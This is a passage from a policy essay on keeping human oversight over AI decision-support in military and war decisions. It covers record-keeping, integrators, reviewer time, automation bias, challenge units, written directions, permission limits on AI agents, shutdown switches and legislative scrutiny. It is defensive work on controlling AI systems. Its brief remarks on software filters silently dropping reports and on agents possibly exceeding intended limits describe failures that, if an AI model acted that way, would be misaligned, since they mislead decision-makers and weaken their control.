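In the earlier example of 40 crisis reports, a leader misjudged the danger because she did not know how often the filter passed each kind of report. A short note above each AI-generated summary could list how many reports came in, how many the filter passed, and when someone last changed its settings. A ministry can write such a note only if it has kept records since long before the crisis.

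Ingvild Bode's AutoPractices project has compiled a detailed list of what to record. The team consulted 49 people from military, technical, legal and political fields through surveys, interviews and workshops. The resulting *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Center for War Studies, 2026) contains 54 sets of practices, from the decision to build a system to its retirement. For example, developers should record which parts of the world the training data covers, because a system that learned from one region may fail in another. Governments should test systems independently rather than rely on the vendor's results. Units should log malfunctions and send what they learn back to the developers. At the UN's informal exchange in Geneva in June, Bode (2026) urged governments to pass such records along the chain of command so that any concerns are passed on with them.

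The toolkit collects the opinions of experts who know the field well, including Toni Erskine and Joanna Bryson, but it includes no test of whether the practices improve decisions. The Center for War Studies team concedes that documentation alone does not reduce risk. Documentation does little good in an organisation where people are reluctant to report that something isn't working.

Someone also has to make sure that the leader understands the note. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) gives this job to *integrators*, the people who fit a system into an organisation. They work between developers, who often know little about war, and users, who often know little about software. The paper's example of what happens without them is a 2025 Signal group chat in which senior US officials discussed a coming attack on Yemen. A journalist was in the group because one official's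 phone had automatically saved the journalist's number under another contact's name. The app's encryption worked, but a trained integrator would probably have objected to planning a military operation on a phone that updated its own contacts.

Müller and colleagues set out ten "pillars" of responsible integration and apply them to an imaginary government that wants to use an off-the-shelf language model in decisions on force. The person integrating the model first asks whether the government should use it at all. If the government goes ahead, she investigates where the model and its training data came from, and logs all inputs and outputs. She builds separate software to check the model's answers against legal and military doctrine, and a central switch to shut the model down. She must also avoid making the approved version so awkward to use that a minister secretly uses the public one.

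An integrator's position is weak because a minister can overrule her, or dismiss her if she is an outside contractor. Müller and colleagues therefore want integrators to have secure contracts and a recognised standing. They report that people have used the pillars in industry, research and teaching, but the application to war is hypothetical.

Restricting AI to particular tasks and settings also makes it easier to know what it left out, because a system with one defined job has fewer ways to mislead. Probasco and colleagues recommend that commanders set when, where and in what context people may use decision-support software. They distinguish predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, which lack good models and data. A headquarters could therefore let staff use software to calculate when a convoy will arrive but not to estimate whether an enemy will surrender. Such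 a rule is hard to enforce with a general-purpose chatbot, which will answer either question.

Probasco and colleagues also recommend that operators pass examinations, units renew their certification, and appointed officers record AI mishaps. *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, an earlier paper from the same Georgetown University research centre, CSET, advises involving senior decision-makers in testing. A minister who has watched a system fail in an exercise will probably remember the failure better than a written warning.

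Military aviation provides some evidence for this approach. The US Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft in 1954, and their rate of serious accidents has since fallen by more than 90%. Mishap reporting and standard procedures probably helped, though aircraft improved and carrier decks became safer in the same decades. Aviators also had thousands of flights a week to learn from, whereas a government makes very few decisions about war.

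### Time to judge

An invented example shows how quickly volume uses up reviewers' time. Six reviewers who each work eight hours have 2,880 minutes between them:

2,880 / 200 = 14.4 minutes for each of 200 recommendations

2,880 / 2,000 ≈ 1.4 minutes for each of 2,000 recommendations

A reviewer with 14 minutes can open the underlying reports and perhaps telephone someone who knows the area, while 1.4 minutes is enough to read the summary. Target numbers in recent wars would allow times between these two. *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (Foreign Policy, 2026) reports that US forces in Iran used AI to help prioritise targets and build strike packages, and that they struck about 340 targets a day. At that rate, a team of six would have 8.4 minutes for each target. A real campaign would have more reviewers, but they would also spend time on recommendations they rejected.

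Organisations often respond to a dangerous process by requiring another approval. Suppose that a reviewer who spends 1.4 minutes on a bad recommendation has a 20% chance of catching it, and that half the time gives her half the chance. If the same six people must now approve everything twice, each look lasts about 43 seconds and has a 10% chance of success. Even if the two looks are independent, together they catch only

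1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

of the bad recommendations, slightly fewer than the single look did. Hiring six more reviewers would restore the 1.4 minutes and raise the figure to 36%. If 3% of the 2,000 recommendations were bad, about 38 of those 60 would still get through. If the original six had only 200 recommendations and caught 90% of the bad ones, fewer than one a day would get through.

Two reviewers approving the same decision are not independent, so a second approval may catch fewer errors than an independent review would. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues compared people monitoring a simulated flight alone and in pairs. Pairs were just as likely as individuals to miss problems that the automation had missed and to follow its wrong instructions.

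Limiting volume means that many good recommendations will be among the 1,800 that nobody considers. Someone must also choose the 200 that go forward, and if software chooses them, reviewers again depend on a selection they have not checked. A commander can reduce this problem by setting the priorities herself, for instance by sending forward only what the day's plan requires.

Sampling can help too. At 12 minutes per item, the six reviewers could check a random 240 of the 2,000 items and would find about seven bad ones, enough to show that the system was faulty. But they would not be able to identify the roughly 53 bad items left in the rest. Sampling is therefore a poor way to approve a list of targets, though it works well for checking a filter that sorts messages.

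Reviewers also miss more errors when errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for tools. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Airports counter this by projecting fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags. A headquarters could likewise plant recommendations it knew were bad, provided it removed them before anyone acted on them. This would keep reviewers alert and show inspectors how many of the planted errors the reviewers caught.

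No head of government will review 2,000 recommendations. She may see three options and have all morning to consider them. But if her staff rushed through thousands of items to produce those options, taking her time will not reveal what they missed.

### A source outside the software

Suppose a filter drops 10% of the important reports. Even an excellent analyst cannot find the missing ones if she reads only what the filter passes. If a separate team searched the raw reports and missed 20% of the important ones, and the two sets of misses were unrelated, only 2% would escape both. Adding more readers of the filtered reports would not have this benefit. Since doing everything twice would cancel the software's savings, a ministry might reserve parallel analysis for the few judgments on which war depends, such as whether an adversary intends to attack.

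It also helps if people form a view before they see the AI's. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, such as by making them decide first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. Participants were choosing healthier ingredients for meals, so this is only indirect evidence about war. Participants also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so busy officials might well ask to have them removed.

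A separate team is of little use if nobody wants to hear from it. *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, Erskine's submission to the UN secretary-general, collects recommendations from more than 20 researchers. One of them, Yee-Kuang Heng of the University of Tokyo, recommends a "challenge function" that would routinely question AI-supported intelligence before a crisis begins.

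After the surprise attack of 1973, Israel did something similar by creating a military intelligence unit whose job is to argue against the prevailing assessment. The unit still existed when Hamas surprised Israel in October 2023. One failure does not prove that the unit was useless, but people may learn to discount someone whose job is to disagree. In experiments with small groups, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that people who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking than people playing devil's advocate. A ministry might therefore gain more by protecting analysts who disagree with the software than by assigning someone to disagree.

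Analysts can check an AI's work independently only if they can still do that work themselves, which is the main reason to train without AI. A headquarters could switch off its planning software in one exercise in four and compare the resulting plans with those made using the software. The US Naval Academy did something comparable in 2015, when it resumed teaching navigation by the stars nearly two decades after dropping it, partly because an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation. Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that airline pilots' skill at flying by hand was related to how much they had recently done it. This is modest evidence that practice preserves skill, and there seems to be no similar evidence for strategic judgment.

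Osonde Osoba, another contributor to Erskine's submission, points out that useful specialisation involves losing some skills. The skills worth practising are those an officer needs to notice when the software's answer is wrong.

### Authority to refuse

An official who spots an error needs a way to stop it going further. The practices in the Center for War Studies toolkit include slowing a system down, overriding it and switching it off. Bode also wants *contestation mechanisms*, through which users can check an AI's output against other intelligence and challenge it. In a ministry, an analyst's challenge might stay attached to the recommendation until a named person outside her chain of command had answered it. Challenging a recommendation would have to be about as easy as accepting it, because tired people would otherwise accept it.

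In Britain, if a minister wants to spend public money in a way that a department's top official considers improper or poor value, the official must ask for a written direction, which the government normally publishes. The minister can still go ahead, but cannot claim later that nobody objected. A similar rule could let an intelligence chief decline to endorse an AI-based assessment unless a minister ordered her in writing to proceed. Publication of the order could be delayed for as long as secrecy required.

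Such a rule would not stop a determined government. In March 2003, Admiral Sir Michael Boyce, the head of Britain's armed forces, demanded a clear assurance that invading Iraq would be lawful. He got it, and the invasion began within days.

When a machine acts too fast for anyone to object, people have to decide beforehand what to refuse. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea. It argues that the more familiar phrase "meaningful human control" suggests micromanagement, which becomes unworkable as machines grow more autonomous. Its alternative comes from mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the acceptable risk and the constraints, and subordinates choose how to carry it out, but the commander remains responsible for the result.

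An AI agent gathering intelligence in a crisis might have permission to search archives and redirect satellites but not to send a drone within 50 kilometres of a border. Whoever set that limit would have refused a provocative flight before the agent could attempt it. The agent's permission might also expire after 12 hours unless an officer renewed it.

Mission command works among people because they trust and understand one another. Hepworth and colleagues accept that several of its principles apply to machines only in some contexts. An agent might interpret "avoid provocation" differently from the general who wrote it, which is a reason to enforce the distance limit with ordinary code, as Davidovic recommends. The approach also suits operations better than the decision to start a war, because a government can't give a machine a purpose that its ministers are still debating. Hepworth and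 colleagues illustrate their concept with a fictional scenario and don't report a trial.

### Someone who answers for the result

People seem to check more carefully when they are answerable for the result. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) told some participants in a simulated flight that they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants made fewer automation bias errors than the others. They were students with little at stake, but the finding supports naming in advance the person who will have to explain a decision.

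Sienknecht's *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* proposes a new AI oversight body that would create the conditions for assigning proxy responsibility to particular people. Proxy responsibility means that one actor takes responsibility for the decisions of another that cannot bear it, such as an AI system. In Erskine's submission, Sienknecht describes a state-level department that would advise leaders on the resort to force, with experts in law, ethics and technology and members of civil society. In the same document, Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams suggest an independent regulator to check risk assessments, and think that the control of other hazardous technologies, such as nuclear power, could be a starting point.

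Sienknecht's proposed department would take responsibility for AI, but it could also give a president someone to blame. Erskine recommends that states explicitly declare that guidance from AI does not shift or reduce the responsibility of political and military leaders. The two proposals are compatible if the department is responsible for whether the system was fit for its task and the leader is responsible for the war. Sienknecht would place the department within the military, which would give it access but make it harder to halt a system that generals wanted. A separate regulator could halt such a system more easily but would have less access. Neither proposal comes with evidence from a working example.

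### Legislatures, courts and the public

Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House national security lawyer, describes a further obstacle in *The Double Black Box* (2025). One black box is the secrecy around national security, and the other is AI whose workings even experts struggle to explain. Each has a partial remedy when it occurs alone. Legislators with security clearances can question the officials behind a secret decision, and outside researchers can test an opaque model that is open to the public. When a secret agency uses an opaque model, outside researchers have no access to the model, and officials cannot fully explain it to legislators.

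Even without AI, access to secrets has not always been enough for meaningful oversight. Before Congress voted in October 2002 to authorise war with Iraq, US intelligence agencies gave it a classified estimate of about 90 pages on Iraqi weapons. The State Department's intelligence bureau had disagreed with the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. According to later press accounts, only a handful of senators read the whole document.

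The British House of Commons was more assertive in August 2013, when it voted 285 to 272 against a government motion on military action in Syria. The government had published an intelligence assessment beforehand, but memories of Iraq probably influenced members more.

Deeks has proposed that Congress regulate high-risk national security AI much as it regulates covert action. Under the covert action law, a president must approve each operation in writing and inform the intelligence committees, or only eight congressional leaders in the most sensitive cases. For AI, a president might have to approve the use of a model to recommend military action against another state. This would inform legislators about the system without revealing it to adversaries. Legislators would still need technical staff who could test whether the system works.

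American law does not go this far. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways in *AI Decision Support Systems*, even the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons leaves out decision-support software, which has received little policy scrutiny.

Australia has a permanent inspector-general for its intelligence agencies who can demand secret documents. According to Sarah Logan, a contributor to Erskine's submission, the inspector-general has reported on the agencies' use of AI and found that many were actively setting up governance boards and paying attention to ethics. Logan wants the agencies to discuss accuracy as well. She is right, because an assessment can be free of bias against any group and still be wrong about an enemy's plans.

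Courts rarely review decisions to use force. In 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that US officials had linked to chemical weapons. The evidence for the link later looked weak, and the owner sued. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case because it would have required judges to second-guess the president's decision to attack. The owner of a factory picked out by an AI system would probably lose too. Court cases can still make information public, as the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon did by revealing how the department tests new versions of a model.

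Although the public cannot check a classified assessment, it can judge the rules for producing one. A government could publish which uses of AI it forbids, who must approve the others and, after some delay, how often reviewers rejected what the software proposed. In Erskine's submission, Deeks recommends that armed forces also review AI errors openly, with reviews of civilian casualties as a model. Even a perfect explanation of how a model works would not tell citizens why their country was at war, and Bianca Baggiarini, another contributor, warns against letting technical transparency replace political transparency.

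### Whether slower deciders lose

All these measures take time, and an enemy may not wait. Osoba describes a hypothetical case in which inefficient safeguards on AI slow a state's decisions so much that the state becomes less able to deter an attack. This objection is serious, but how serious depends on how much time there is to decide.

A ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, and a network's defenders may have little longer to stop malicious software from spreading. That leaves no time for group deliberation, so oversight has to come earlier, when people test the system and set its limits. Those limits can favour responses that would not start a war. In Erskine's submission, Benjamin Zala of Monash University recommends restricting what governments use AI-assisted warning data for, and gives calculating evasive manoeuvres as a suitable use. If a missile warning is false, a ship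 that turns away loses a few minutes, but one that fires at the supposed attacker may kill people and provoke a real attack. Deeks adds that adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's, which is a reason not to deploy systems less accurate than people.

A nuclear warning may leave a president about ten minutes to decide whether to launch land-based missiles before they are destroyed. Adding reviewers would not help much. But policy partly sets that deadline, because a country whose submarines would survive the attack can retaliate later. Its government can gain time to decide by planning, years in advance, to rely on weapons that don't need to be launched on warning.

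Leaders usually have days or weeks to decide whether to start a war. The United States began bombing Afghanistan 26 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 1982 the first ships of Britain's task force left for the Falkland Islands three days after Argentina invaded, and took weeks to arrive. If a government has 48 hours to decide, two hours of independent checking take about 4% of that time. Forces can often prepare during the check, although their preparations may alarm an adversary, as mobilisation did in 1914.

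Nobody knows how much time people need to make a good decision about war. Neil Renic of the University of Copenhagen, who also contributed to Erskine's submission, argues for keeping some slack in the process so that people can respond to situations the software's designers did not anticipate. He suggests virtual reality exercises in which researchers vary the time participants have and observe how the quality of decisions changes. The results would help governments decide which checks they have time for in a crisis.

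Fast software can also make a decision seem more urgent than it is, especially when rival states' systems react to each other. Müller and colleagues suggest "action rate limiters" to slow such exchanges. A limiter could be dangerous if the rival were really attacking, so it would suit troop movements and public threats better than missile defence. For decisions that could start a war, a government could also require anyone who wants to skip the normal checks to say what would be lost by waiting an hour.
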